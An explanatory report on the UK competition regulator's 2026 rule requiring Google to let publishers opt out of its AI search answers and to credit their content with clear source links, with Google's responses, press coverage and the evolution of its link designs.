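# Google's commitment to clearer source links in AI search answers after the 2026 UK ruling

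## What are Google's AI answers, and why do publishers depend on the links in them?

On 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of the AI-written answers in its search engine, and to credit the content it does use with clear links. Google announced the same day that it was testing a control for website owners and new designs for its links. Most of the order, including the duty to credit sources, took effect on 3 December 2026.

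The final text of the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) defines a "publisher" as anyone who makes content available on the web, which includes recipe bloggers as well as national newspapers. The BBC, the Financial Times, Guardian Media Group, Trainline, Skyscanner and Yelp all responded to the CMA's consultation.

### From a list of links to a written answer

For most of its history, Google Search was a way to find pages that other people had written. Google's crawler, a program called Googlebot, goes from page to page and collects their content for an index. When someone types a query, Google ranks the relevant pages in the index and lists links to them, each with a title and usually a line or two of text from the page, called a snippet. The snippet helps the user choose a page, but the user has to go to the site to read it.

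An AI Overview is a summary that Google puts at or near the top of many of these results pages. According to *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026), Google's Gemini models write the summary from pages in the index, and Google shows links to those pages with it. The ranked list still appears further down. When someone types an ordinary search, Google decides whether to show an AI Overview, so users don't have to ask for one.

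AI Mode replaces the list with a written reply that has links in or beside it, and the user can then ask a follow-up. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones (Kanchwala, *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, October 2026). *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) cites data from the web-analytics firm Similarweb showing that the average number of prompts per session had more than doubled since January. Each additional reply gives the user another chance to follow a link, but it may also give them what they wanted without following one.

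The two features have become less distinct. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors in July that Google had recently joined them into "one seamless Search experience", and Google had already told the CMA that users move from one to the other while keeping the context of their query. The UK rule treats them as one category. Here, "AI answer" means the text in either.

Google's chatbot app, also called Gemini, is a separate product, and the UK duty to credit sources does not cover it. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the app passed one billion monthly users in the autumn, a number that is easy to confuse with the figures for AI Mode.

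### One search, followed through

Suppose a gardener in Leeds types "when should I prune a plum tree". A small gardening magazine has a good page on the subject, for which it paid a horticulturist. (The magazine and all the numbers in this example are invented.)

On an old-style results page, the gardener sees the magazine's link among ten or so others, reads the snippet and clicks. The magazine's page opens with two advertisements and an invitation to subscribe. The magazine's software records a visit from Google. Visits that reach a site through a link on another site are called referral traffic.

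To produce an AI Overview, Google first retrieves several pages about plum trees, including the magazine's. A Gemini model then uses them to write a two-sentence answer that recommends pruning in summer, because fungal disease is less likely to get into the cuts. Retrieving pages at the time of the search and writing the answer from them is called grounding. It differs from training, in which a developer builds a model's general abilities from a huge body of text long before the search. Because a grounded answer is written from particular pages, Google can link to them.

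The link to the magazine's page in or beside the answer is called a source link. An inline link is a source link placed within the text, next to the words it supports. Attribution means showing which pages an answer draws on and giving the reader a way to reach them.

Each time Google shows someone the magazine's link, that is one impression. The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions. If Google shows the link 1,000 times in AI answers and 20 people click it, the rate is 20 / 1,000, or 2%.

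A site's visits from search are therefore its impressions multiplied by its click-through rate, and much of the dispute between Google and publishers is about which of the two numbers to look at. Suppose the magazine's page used to get 50 clicks per 1,000 impressions as an ordinary result, a rate of 5%. At 2%, it would need 2,500 impressions to get the same 50 clicks. If an AI answer makes people less likely to click, the magazine's visits won't fall as long as the answer also leads people to search enough to make up the difference. Otherwise the magazine loses readers, even if its name appears more often than before.

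Whether people click also depends on what they ask. The gardener who only wanted the month already has it and has little reason to follow a link, but one who wants photographs of where to make the cut may still click.

### The exchange of content for visitors

Google does not normally pay publishers for the pages it crawls. Publishers have instead received visitors, whom they turn into income through advertising, subscriptions or sales. The consultation version of the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) starts from this arrangement, in which publishers let Google crawl their content and Google presents it in its results with links back to their sites. The law firm Steptoe says the arrangement involves a degree of quid pro quo, but calls AI Overviews and AI Mode "more of a one-way street", since users who get their answer from the AI may never visit the publisher's site.

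Publishers say this is already happening. A January 2026 news report carried by LexisNexis described their complaint that the summaries discourage clicks to the original pages, which cuts traffic and advertising revenue. The CMA also wrote that publishers were facing a decline in referrals. The European Publishers Council, a trade body, argued in its submission to the regulator that Google was using publishers' dependence on it for visibility to obtain material for its AI products, and that this risked weakening long-term investment in journalism. Press Gazette, a trade title for British journalism, quoted the CMA's view that the limits Google placed on publishers could restrict their ability to invest in new content, and that the effect might be especially significant for news.

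Publishers who dislike the new terms cannot easily leave Google Search. Google handles more than 90% of general search queries in the UK, according to a CMA figure repeated in SCL's *CMA proposes package of measures to improve Google search services in UK* (2026). Using data from a set of news and press publishers, the CMA found that Google Search and Google's article feed, Discover, together supplied 37% of their online referrals, more than all other third-party sources combined. That figure rests on 13 responses and covers only referrals, so it excludes readers who go straight to a newspaper's site or app. The CMA concluded that publishers had no realistic option but to let Google crawl their content.

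Googlebot gathers pages for both the ranked list and the AI answers, so publishers that let it crawl their pages for search also let it crawl them for AI. Publishers had a setting that kept their text out of the AI answers, but it also removed their snippets from the ordinary results, which was likely to reduce their visits from those results.

Google disputes that the exchange has broken down, saying that AI features make people search more and then send them on to the web. In July Pichai said that AI Mode was adding to the total number of queries and that Google was sending billions of clicks to websites every week through its AI features. Kanchwala reported that by October Pichai was crediting those features with the strongest yearly growth in search queries for five years. More queries can mean more impressions, but a publisher's clicks also depend on the click-through rate. Publishers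 can't calculate that rate from "billions of clicks" unless Google also discloses how many links it displayed. The total also doesn't show how many clicks the same searches would have produced with a plain list of results, so publishers could be losing readers even if all of Pichai's figures are correct.

Links in AI answers are also useful when nobody clicks them. The CMA argued that attribution lets consumers check whether an answer is true and shows them where content comes from, which helps publishers sustain the value of their brands. The gardener who sees the magazine's name beside the advice on plums may remember it next time. But a publisher that relies on advertising earns nothing from that recognition until the reader visits its site.

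### How many people see AI answers

Google's most recent user totals for both features date from 3 June 2026, the day of the ruling. Its blog post that day, *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, reported more than 2.5 billion monthly active users for AI Overviews and more than one billion monthly users for AI Mode. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026) still used the June figure.

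Use of these features has grown quickly. A year earlier, Storyboard18's *AI overviews and AI mode are dramatically improving Search* (2025) reported more than two billion users for AI Overviews. At about the same time, Search Engine Journal reported more than 75 million daily users for AI Mode, which had just become available worldwide in 40 languages. A daily count can't be compared directly with a monthly one.

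Google did not break down the user totals by country in its June post, so they don't show how many people in the UK are affected. Because AI Overviews appear without being requested, a "user" may be someone who typed an ordinary search and scrolled past the summary. People choose AI Mode more deliberately, and it accounts for a much smaller share of searches. Goodwin put it at 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's dataset in October 2026. That is one firm's sample, but it suggests that, for now, most publishers face the problem mainly on the ordinary results page, where an AI Overview can sit above their links.

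### The road to the June 2026 rule

Since January 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has allowed the CMA to give a very large digital firm "strategic market status". The firm must have revenue above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide, according to Steptoe. The CMA must also find that the firm has large and lasting power in a particular digital activity, and that its position there is strategically important. The status lets the CMA write binding rules, called conduct requirements, for the firm in that activity. It is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the CMA does not first have to prove that the firm abused its position, as it would in a traditional competition case. The CMA must, however, consult the public and show that each rule is proportionate.

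The CMA opened its investigation into Google's search business on 14 January 2025 and designated Google as having strategic market status in general search services on 10 October. It counted AI Overviews and AI Mode as part of general search but excluded the Gemini assistant from the designation.

On 28 January 2026 the CMA published a draft of the publisher rule for consultation. Google responded in March and said it was developing a way for sites to opt out specifically of AI features in Search. On 19 May, while the CMA was still working on the final text, Google announced further changes to build AI more deeply into Search, including AI agents. The CMA said its rule would apply to those changes, and that it might bring forward further measures if publishers were not getting a fair exchange of value.

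The final rule, the Publisher Conduct Requirement, followed on 3 June 2026. It was the first conduct requirement that the CMA had imposed on any company. The regulator's summary page, the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), lists five obligations, which fall into three parts:

- **Control:** Google must give publishers effective means of withholding their search content from its generative AI.
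- **Transparency:** Google must explain how it uses that content in its AI and give publishers detailed figures on how users engage with it in AI answers.
- **Attribution:** Google must take reasonable steps to credit the content clearly and accurately, give users a clear way to reach it, and publish an explanation of its approach.

The CMA gave Google six months to comply with all of this except the requirement to let publishers withhold individual pages or sections of a site from grounding, for which Google has nine months, until early March 2027. The rule does not require Google to pay for the content it uses, but the CMA expects publishers to be in a stronger position to negotiate payment once they can refuse that use.

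## What did Google promise in June 2026?

Google made two fairly specific promises on 3 June 2026. It said it would test a control that lets a site opt out of AI answers but stay in the ordinary results, and that it would give website owners new reports on how their pages appear in those answers. Neither promise covered attribution, and on source links Google said only that it was "continuing to experiment with a range of new link designs". The demand for clearer credit came from the CMA's order, which binds Google whether it agrees or not, although some press accounts reported that Google had agreed to credit its sources more clearly.

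### The post of 3 June

Mrinalini Loew, Google's general manager of search ecosystem according to Fortune (2026), wrote the company's blog post that day. Loew first wrote that Google had added more inline links to its AI answers, along with previews of the linked websites. Google had also extended Preferred Sources, which lets users pick sites they want to see more often, to AI answers, and had begun to label links to publications that a user subscribes to.

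Google had already made all of these changes before the CMA issued its order, though well after the CMA had published a draft. Most of them date from 6 May, when Google published *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*. Google extended Preferred Sources on 27 May, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (2026).

Only the sentence about experiments described future work on links. Loew gave no date for a new design, didn't describe what a clear credit would look like, and gave publishers no way to measure whether the links had improved. Google could test new designs, adopt none of them and still have done what it said. The stated aim of the experiments was to make links "more useful", which does not necessarily mean clearer. A link to further reading, for example, can be useful without showing which page the answer came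 from.

Loew didn't mention the order in the post or use the word "attribution", and referred to the CMA only once, as an example of the regulators that Google was "engaging with".

Loew gave more detail about the opt-out control, a switch in Search Console, Google's free tool that shows site owners how their pages perform in Search. If an owner uses it, Google will not show the site in AI answers or base them on its pages, and the site will get no impressions or traffic from them. Google said it would not use the choice as a ranking signal in the rest of Search. The new reports would show impressions, the pages that appeared in AI answers and the countries where they appeared, with more figures to follow "over time". Site owners can check whether Google has delivered the switch and the reports by looking in their accounts.

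The control gives publishers no say in the design of their links, although Loew described it as a way for site owners to "manage how their links and content appear". PPC Land explained that the switch has two positions and covers a whole site. The gardening magazine from the earlier example could use it to leave AI answers altogether, but not to make Google print the magazine's name beside the advice on plums. The control helps publishers that want to stay in the answers and get proper credit only indirectly, if the risk of losing them gives Google a reason to credit them better.

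### From exploring to testing

Google had been talking about an opt-out since 28 January, the day the CMA published its draft rule. In a post that day, *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, Google wrote that it was "exploring" ways to let sites leave its AI features and warned that new controls must not break Search or make it confusing. The post covered only controls, although the CMA's draft also included a duty to attribute.

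PPC Land reports that a senior Google executive told a London conference in February that building the opt-out was a "huge engineering project". The difficulty was keeping pages out of the AI answers while Google still indexed and ranked them normally.

In its public reply to the consultation on 18 March, Google (2026) wrote that it was now "developing" the opt-out, and that it supported the CMA's goals of fairness and of choice and control for publishers. Its only remark on source links was that features like AI Overviews already make them "more prominent". Google did not offer to change how it credited publishers.

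Google was less friendly in its formal response to the regulator, arguing that some of the four sets of rules then under consultation would have "disproportionate and detrimental consequences" for users, publishers and others. The CMA records that Google also opposed any attribution requirement, saying it already had an incentive to credit its sources.

In just over four months, Google went from exploring an opt-out to testing one, while arguing against a binding duty on attribution. The June post did not withdraw that argument, so it is hard to read the post as agreeing to the duty.

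### How the press described it

The clearest claim of an agreement came from the San Francisco news site SFist. The standfirst of *Google to Add Clearer Sources In AI Searches* (Maxwell, 2026) said that Google had "agreed to add clearer attributions and links to sources". Further down, however, Maxwell wrote that the CMA had "ordered" clearer attribution, citing a report by Ars Technica. The only announcements Maxwell attributed to Google were the opt-out test and the new reports. The article quoted nobody at Google agreeing to anything about attribution, so "agreed" seems to come from conflating the CMA's order with Google's announcement.

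*Google must let UK publishers opt out of AI search* (2026), a Reuters report published by ARY News, presented clear attribution as something the CMA would require. It reported Google as saying only that it was increasing the number of links in AI answers. This differs slightly from Loew's statement that Google had already increased them. More links do not necessarily make attribution clearer. A row of eight links at the foot of an answer may leave the reader less sure which page supports which sentence than a single link beside the relevant sentence would.

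SFist's standfirst made Google look more willing than its own post did, but other outlets made the CMA look weaker than it was by describing its order as a request or advice. SiliconANGLE (2026) listed attribution among the product changes that Google "will implement", but wrote that the CMA had "asked" for it. Tech Times' *Google Urged by UK's CMA to Put Clearer Links in AI Results* (2026) made the ruling sound like advice in its headline. It also said the CMA was urging Google to secure content deals with publications, which the rule does not require.

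Reports that kept to the opt-out control were better supported. Engadget's *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results* described the test and the plan to extend it beyond the UK. According to the standfirst of *Google regulation crackdown in UK over AI use of publisher content* (Ponsford, 2026), Google would make global changes "giving publishers control", which fairly summarizes what Loew wrote.

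### A product plan, a statement of compliance and a legal duty

Google's June post is easier to understand as a product plan, which the company can revise or drop. Publishers have no obvious way to hold Google to a sentence about experiments.

In a statement of compliance, by contrast, Google would tell the CMA or the public how it intends to meet the rule, or that it has met it. Before the ruling, Google told the CMA that it intended to release key parts of the new opt-out control within the proposed six months and expected to launch some of them in June. It kept to that schedule, but both statements were about the opt-out, not attribution.

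The rule requires Google to make fuller statements. Within a month of the order, Google had to give the CMA a written plan for complying, which the CMA expected to cover Google's internal policies, its technical monitoring of them and its oversight arrangements. Google also had to appoint a "nominated officer" to oversee compliance. According to PPC Land, the first compliance report covers 3 June to 3 December 2026 and is due by 3 January 2027. The officer must explain in the report how far Google has complied and provide supporting data and internal documents. Google must therefore formally state whether its source links meet the rule by about a month after the duty began.

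The duty lasts until 10 October 2030, when Google's current designation ends, and it binds Google regardless of what Loew wrote about links. Doing what Loew promised in the post would not be enough to meet it, because Google could try many new designs and still fall short. Google could also comply with a design it has never announced, so the lack of a pledge in June is poor evidence that it intended to ignore the rule. Without a pledge, however, publishers lack a public account, in Google's own words, of what it thought clear attribution would involve.

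For the opt-out control, it is harder to separate what Google planned from what it was required to do. PPC Land argues that the CMA's rule compelled the control and that its launch on the day of the ruling was no coincidence. The dates partly support this, since Google first mentioned the idea on the day the draft rule appeared. But Google launched the test six months before the law required it to have a control, so it is fair to call the timing voluntary, though less fair to say the same of the decision to build the control.

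PPC Land pointed out in June that the reports gave impressions but apparently not clicks, which the rule would require by December. Google began adding clicks on 1 December, two days before the deadline. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the new figures. Google presented them as a way to help websites reach an audience, but the timing suggests that the deadline mattered too.

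### What was for the UK and what was for everyone

The only worldwide promise in Google's June post covers the control and the reports. Google said it would start with a subset of website owners in the UK, test both features thoroughly and then offer them globally. It gave no date for the global launch.

Google has since partly kept the promise. According to Herdl's *Search generative AI controls rolling out beyond the UK*, a post on an agency's blog, website owners in the US and other countries say they have seen the control in Search Console. This evidence is second-hand and doesn't show how many sites have the control. The evidence for the reports comes from Google itself, which Schwartz quotes as saying that "sites globally" can see clicks from AI features.

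Loew did not tie the link changes to any country. Google had presented them as general improvements to Search, so publishers outside the UK had reason to expect them too, but only as a matter of Google's product policy.

The legal duty is narrower and depends on where the reader is. The draft rule left this unclear, and Google objected that it might cover answers shown to people outside the UK. The CMA's final version covers only AI answers shown to users in the UK, but it protects publishers from any country. Google must therefore clearly credit an Ohio magazine when it uses the magazine to answer a gardener in Leeds, but the rule doesn't apply to answers shown in Ohio, even if they are based on a magazine published in Leeds. Google may well find it simpler to use one design everywhere, but it did not promise in June to apply the UK's attribution standard worldwide.

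### What Google has said since

In an August summary of the rule, the CMA wrote that it expected Google to start making changes before the December deadline. Google kept changing its links through the summer and autumn, and generally described the changes as helping people explore the web.

Google added carousels of links on developing news topics to AI Overviews in June and to AI Mode in August, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Also Gains Link Carousels For Developing Topics* (2026). The article quotes Robby Stein of Google, who wrote that the goal of the August addition was to make it easy "to connect with original coverage and a range of perspectives".

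On 15 October, four months after the ruling and seven weeks before the duty took effect, Google published the wording closest to the pledge that SFist had reported. The summary of *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announces "clearer links" in AI Mode and AI Overviews, along with information about the sources. This product announcement was more concrete than the sentence about experiments. *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Google was adding more inline links to both features. Google was also testing clickable names of creators and publishers in video results, and a visible publisher's name is much closer to attribution than an extra link is.

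On 24 November, *Google gives publishers more visibility in AI Mode* (Keverenge, 2026) reported the first appearance of "Dive Deeper", a section below the answer in AI Mode with links to related articles. These links may well bring publishers some readers. But Google didn't necessarily use the related articles to write the answer, so readers can't tell from a "Dive Deeper" link alone where a statement came from.

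Google's last announcement before the deadline, *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026), introduced the click figures on 1 December. It also introduced Favorites, which Google offered to websites as a way to grow their audience. Google repeated its claim of billions of clicks a week, but that number doesn't measure how accurate the credits are.

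## What does the UK rule require of source links?

Paragraph 8 of the UK rule, which the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* sets out in full, determines whether Google's source links are legally adequate. It requires Google to take "reasonable steps" to credit content clearly and accurately, and to explain its approach to attribution and how it ensures and measures the factuality of its AI answers. It does not fix the number, size or position of source links, or set a target for clicks.

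The CMA explains how it interprets the rule in a separate guide, *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*. Google may depart from the notes if it can show that its approach still complies with the rule, but it must report how far it has followed them.

### The duty to give credit

The rule does not define "reasonable steps", but the phrase means Google must make a reasonable effort to credit sources correctly rather than guarantee that every credit is right. If one AI Overview names the wrong gardening site, Google has not necessarily broken the rule. Google would find it much harder to defend a design that it knew regularly put links beside statements the linked pages didn't support.

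Credit has to be both clear and accurate. A correct link to the gardening magazine may still be unclear if it is hidden behind an unlabelled icon. Credit is inaccurate if the magazine's name appears beside advice it never published, even in large type.

Users must also have a clear means of reaching the content. A working link to the magazine's page on plum trees would meet this requirement, but the magazine's name alone would not. A link to the magazine's home page may not be enough, because the CMA wrote that users must be able to access "that Search Content", meaning the content that Google's crawler collected, and a gardener who lands on the home page still has to look for the article.

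In meeting these requirements, Google must take account of "broader end-user experience, design aesthetics and source diversity". This gives it some room to refuse what publishers want. Google could reject a row of large logos because it makes the answer hard to read, or link to two magazines once each instead of linking to one of them twice. The CMA did not rank these considerations against clarity or accuracy. The most natural reading is that Google can use them to decide how to give credit but must still give it, though Google could argue for a looser reading. In January, the CMA's *Consultation* (2026) said that the CMA expected to consult Ofcom, which has duties on media plurality, when judging how Google had weighed the considerations.

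### The duty to explain

Google must write its explanation for publishers, to help them decide whether to use the opt-out control. The CMA expects the explanation to cover how Google identifies which content to credit, how it monitors the accuracy of its credits, and how publishers can find content that Google has credited wrongly.

The explanation must also deal with factuality, which is separate from attribution. Suppose an AI Overview tells the gardener in Leeds to prune a plum tree in winter and credits the magazine. If the magazine's page recommends summer, Google has credited it with advice it never gave. If the page recommends winter, the credit is accurate but the gardener still gets bad advice.

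Google must take reasonable steps to make its credits accurate, but paragraph 8 only requires it to explain what it does about the factual accuracy of its answers. The CMA accepts that AI answers "cannot always be completely accurate" and expects Google to describe how it deals with errors.

In the notes, the CMA also says it expects Google to put the explanation somewhere accessible, such as its existing help pages, direct publishers to it and keep it up to date. Google should also ask publishers where the explanation is unclear or incomplete, and act on their answers.

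Google may leave out commercial information if disclosing it might significantly harm its legitimate business interests, but it must tell the CMA what it has left out and why. The CMA does not allow Google to withhold information merely because it might lead a publisher to opt out, or because Google does not disclose it now. Without the first restriction, Google could have withheld much of what publishers most need to know, since the facts that matter to their decision are also those that might lead them to opt out.

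### What changed after the January draft

The draft rule required Google to take reasonable steps to ensure that its AI answers "sufficiently attributed" publishers' content. Many respondents wanted a firmer rule. Some asked the CMA to say more about what "sufficient" meant, and others wanted it to require "prominent" attribution or set a minimum standard. The CMA's list of respondents who wanted the duty to go further includes the BBC, the Financial Times, Guardian Media Group, Daily Mail owner DMG Media, and the News Media Association, whose members publish around 900 British news titles. In *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google's general search services*, DMG Media welcomed the proposals in general but argued that "targeted, proportionate amendments" could make them more workable.

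Google opposed any attribution duty and argued that the opt-out control would give it further reason to credit its sources. The CMA had agreed in January that the risk of losing publishers would push Google towards better attribution, but did not think this would be enough by itself. It kept the duty because of Google's scale and how quickly AI search is changing.

The CMA accepted that "sufficient" was ambiguous. In the final text it replaced the word with the requirements for clear and accurate credit and a clear means of access, which it had spelled out mainly in the draft notes. This helps publishers because those requirements are now binding. But the CMA also moved user experience, aesthetics and source diversity from the notes into the rule, so Google can now rely on them as part of the legal test.

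#### Which sources deserve a link

In the draft notes, the CMA had said that Google should give users a clear route to any content that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that it could not easily tell which content that was. This is hard to tell when, for example, ten pages all recommend pruning in summer. Google could drop any one of them without changing the answer, so no single page seems significant, even though the answer depends on the ten together.

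Google said the test might force it to show dozens of links, some of them irrelevant or unreliable. It said this would make Search worse, damage users' trust and harm publishers' reputations, and that the proposed duty might bring publishers fewer clicks instead of more.

The argument has some merit against very long lists of links, because a good source listed with twenty others may well get fewer clicks than one listed with three. It is much weaker against crediting sources clearly in general, because Google could make four links easier to notice without adding a fifth.

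The CMA did not decide whether more links would mean fewer clicks. It dropped the "significant contribution" test because the term was ambiguous and Google would have technical problems applying it. In its summary of the consultation responses, the CMA reports no publisher defending the test. Publishers mainly complained that the whole duty was too vague.

Dropping the test did not obviously narrow the duty. The final rule has no threshold, so read literally it covers every publisher's content in an answer, however small the contribution. In practice, "reasonable steps" and the allowance for user experience will probably let Google leave some sources out. Google therefore chooses which pages to credit and must explain how, but a publisher it leaves out can no longer cite a test that its page would have passed.

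#### How prominent the links must be

In January, the CMA said that "sufficient" attribution concerned prominence as well as accuracy. It recognised a link between poor prominence and low click-through rates, citing evidence from publishers, including one that complained that links appeared only sporadically and another that said they were often too subtle to give users a reason to click.

However, publishers disagreed on a remedy. One wanted more links in the text of the answer, so that users would not have to tap an icon and search a side panel for the source. Another asked for a prominent logo, with a web address and a headline link more prominent than the answer. Others said the credit must appear at the top of the summary. Any of these could have been the basis for a minimum standard, but it would have tied Google to a particular design.

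The CMA decided against a standard because it thought people could legitimately disagree about the best design, and that prescribing one might make Search worse for users or hinder Google's ability to innovate. It also removed a draft note that would have had Google explain how it made content "sufficiently prominent", saying that the rule now made the point clear. That is only partly true, because although a link that nobody can find is not clear, a small, legible link at the bottom of a long answer could be clear without being prominent. The word "prominent" does not appear in the final rule or its notes.

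#### Figures on factuality

The draft notes also called for "metrics on factuality" to help publishers decide whether to stay in AI answers. Many respondents wanted Google to disclose more data. Publishers had told the CMA that inaccurate summaries damaged their brands and that they did not have the information to monitor these summaries.

Google replied that the proposed disclosures would give competitively sensitive information to its rivals, and that information about factuality would be useless to publishers and might help bad actors game its systems.

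The CMA dropped the metrics. It reasoned that AI answers are inherently probabilistic, and that if only Google had to publish figures, nobody could compare them with those of other services. It also said it had seen no evidence that Google was less factual than comparable services.

The point about comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the publishers. The gardening magazine needs to know how often Google gets its advice wrong, whether or not a rival does worse. In January, the CMA expected its proposals to help publishers judge the risk of poor factuality "without expensive monitoring". The final rule requires Google to explain how it measures factuality but not to share the results, so a publisher that wants figures must still do its own monitoring.

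#### Complaints about wrong credits

Iconic Media, a local news publisher, asked for a quick way to report misleading uses of its content and get them corrected. Guardian Media Group and the press regulator Impress were among those who asked the CMA to require a complaints process for misattribution.

Google said that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its AI answers already dealt effectively with systematic problems. According to the CMA, Google receives hundreds of thousands of pieces of feedback through these buttons worldwide each day and considers them in aggregate. This may help Google find patterns, but a publisher that presses one has no assurance of a reply or a correction. The CMA acknowledged that the buttons were not a two-way process.

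The CMA nevertheless rejected a separate complaints process as more burdensome than necessary, since complaints could come from a significant share of the billions of websites in Google's index. It had also noted in January that AI answers vary when people repeat the same search, which makes individual complaints hard to check. A publisher with a persistent problem could instead withdraw the affected page from AI answers.

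Withdrawing a page is a poor substitute for correcting its attribution, because although Google can no longer use the page, the publisher loses its link and Google can answer the same question from someone else's page. In *The publisher conduct requirement*, its August summary for publishers, the CMA said Google would have to explain how publishers can "flag inaccurate or missing attribution". This goes a little further than the notes, which mention only identifying inaccurate credits, but it does not oblige Google to fix the mistakes that publishers flag.

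### What the credits are for

The attribution duty is meant to let users check answers and to help publishers sustain the value of their brands. The CMA listed publishers' web traffic separately, among the benefits it expects the rule as a whole to support, along with a stronger bargaining position with Google and fairer competition in search.

If users can easily see and open the magazine's page, Google can argue that it has complied even if hardly anyone opens it. Low click numbers might suggest that a link is hard to notice, but they could equally mean that the answer gave people all they wanted. So a publisher could not prove a breach of paragraph 8 just by showing that its traffic had fallen.

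The CMA plans to look at impressions, clicks and referrals when it reviews whether the rule is working. It says it may assess the attribution duty through the number and frequency of links in AI answers or through evidence of users' trust. A count of links would be a weak measure of clarity. The CMA can change the rule if the results are poor.

### Two invented answers

In the first example, the gardener in Leeds reads in an AI Overview that plum trees should be pruned in summer. The link right after that sentence shows the magazine's name and opens its page on plum trees, which gives the same advice. A second sentence, on how much to cut, links to a fruit grower's page that supports it.

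This answer clearly complies. The gardener can see who said what, both credits are correct, and each link opens the right page. The links take up little room, so Google would struggle to argue that they spoil the design.

In the second example, the text is the same but contains no links. A small icon at the end opens a panel with working links to nine pages. The magazine's page is seventh, listed by its headline but without the magazine's name. Six of the pages recommend pruning in summer, two discuss only when to pick plums, and one recommends pruning in winter.

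Google could defend this layout by arguing that the magazine has a link, the panel keeps the answer tidy, and the nine sources offer diversity. The CMA heard a publisher's complaint about icons and side panels and chose not to prohibit them.

The magazine could reply that the gardener cannot tell which page supports the advice. Someone who opened the wrong one would find no support for it, or even a contradiction. The CMA says that compliance with paragraph 8 would ensure "meaningful attribution" and help users assess what they read. A list of nine pages does little for either goal if it does not show which page supports which sentence.

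The magazine probably has the better argument, particularly on clarity, but the wording does not settle the question. The answer would also depend on how often the panel appeared. Google might still have taken reasonable steps if a fault produced the panel in a few searches, but it would have to defend a standard layout as a deliberate choice.

### Where and when the duty applies

The duty protects publishers based in any country, but only in answers shown to people in the UK. The CMA considers it reasonable for Google to rely on the location the user's device reports. The duty therefore applies to answers the gardener sees at home in Leeds, but not to those she or he sees on holiday in Spain.

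The CMA applied the rule to answers that UK users see, partly so that Google would credit British and foreign publishers to the same standard in those answers. It also noted that Google already tracks where its users are, which makes it feasible to limit the rule to UK users.

The CMA explained in January that the duty leaves out the Gemini app because it expected competition from other chatbots to encourage Google to credit sources there. In search, it considered competition too weak to rely on for this. *CMA would put AI assistants on a 12-slot Google choice screen* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September that the CMA's revised plan for a separate measure, a choice of search services on Android and Chrome, would include AI assistants and require clear attribution of publisher sources.

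The CMA gave Google until 3 December 2026 to comply with the rule, including the duty to credit sources and the control that lets publishers withdraw whole directories, such as a newspaper's recipe section. It allowed three more months, until 3 March 2027, only for the control that lets publishers withdraw individual pages. Some reports wrongly said Google had nine months to comply with the whole rule.

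The gap matters for attribution because the CMA relied on page-level withdrawal when it rejected a complaints process. Until March, Google does not have to let a publisher withdraw only the one article that was misreported. The publisher may have to withdraw a whole section of its site or accept the mistake.

### Reports and penalties

Google must account for its source links in its compliance reports. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, each report must describe Google's approach to attribution in detail, along with any changes it has made. Google must also supply every version of its published explanation and say what commercial information it left out. It must summarise any compliance concerns third parties have raised and what it did about them. The nominated officer must declare that they have taken reasonable steps to ensure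 the report is complete and accurate.

The first report, due in January, will be of limited use for judging how well the credits work, because it covers only one day on which the duty was in force. The second covers 4 December 2026 to 3 June 2027 and is due a month later. After that, the CMA will require a report every year, although it may change the schedule.

Google must back its assessment with relevant data, but the CMA's minimum reporting requirements for attribution do not include an error rate. Google could therefore meet them by describing how it checks attribution, without reporting how often it finds wrong credits. The CMA does specifically require data on how many publishers use the opt-out control. It can also ask for more information, and it expects to make Google publish a summary or a non-confidential version of each report.

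In January the CMA had also proposed an independent audit at the outset, mainly to confirm that the opt-out controls worked as Google described. Several publishers and trade bodies supported independent scrutiny. The PPA, which represents magazine publishers, argued before the final decision that "self policing alone would not be sufficient" and called for external oversight and enforceable consequences. Google said an audit would be inefficient and disproportionate.

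The CMA dropped the requirement, reasoning that Google's implementation plan and regular reports made it unnecessary. It can still commission an independent expert's report later, or use its formal powers to gather evidence or open an investigation.

If the CMA finds a breach, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act allows it to order Google to fix it and to fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Google's parent company, Alphabet, takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so the maximum fine would be tens of billions. A fine close to that for unclear links seems very unlikely, especially since the rule leaves so much of the design to Google. The Act also lets anyone who suffers a loss from a breach sue for damages, but a publisher would have to show how much it had lost because of a poor credit rather than because of the AI answer itself.

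## How have the links in Google's AI answers changed?

In early 2026, Google's AI answers usually listed their sources at the end of the text or in a side panel. By late November, some answers had links next to individual statements, previews that appeared when desktop users pointed at a link, and a row of related articles. Google had announced most of these features in May, before the CMA issued its order. During the autumn, it added more features and repeatedly moved, shrank or restored existing links.

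### The first designs

Google launched AI Overviews across the US in May 2024. That August, it added a panel of links to the right of the answer on desktop and small site icons that opened the same links on phones. It also began testing links within the text and introduced them more widely in October. But until May 2026, links in both AI Overviews and AI Mode still tended to appear together at the end of the answer or in a source panel, according to PPC Land (2026).

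On desktop, the panel beside an AI Overview held source cards, small boxes that each link to one page. The search consultant Brodie Clark, quoted in *Google AI Overviews With Unfaded Citation Cards* (Schwartz, 2026), said Google normally showed the first card clearly and faded the ones below it. Readers had to open the panel to see all the cards properly.

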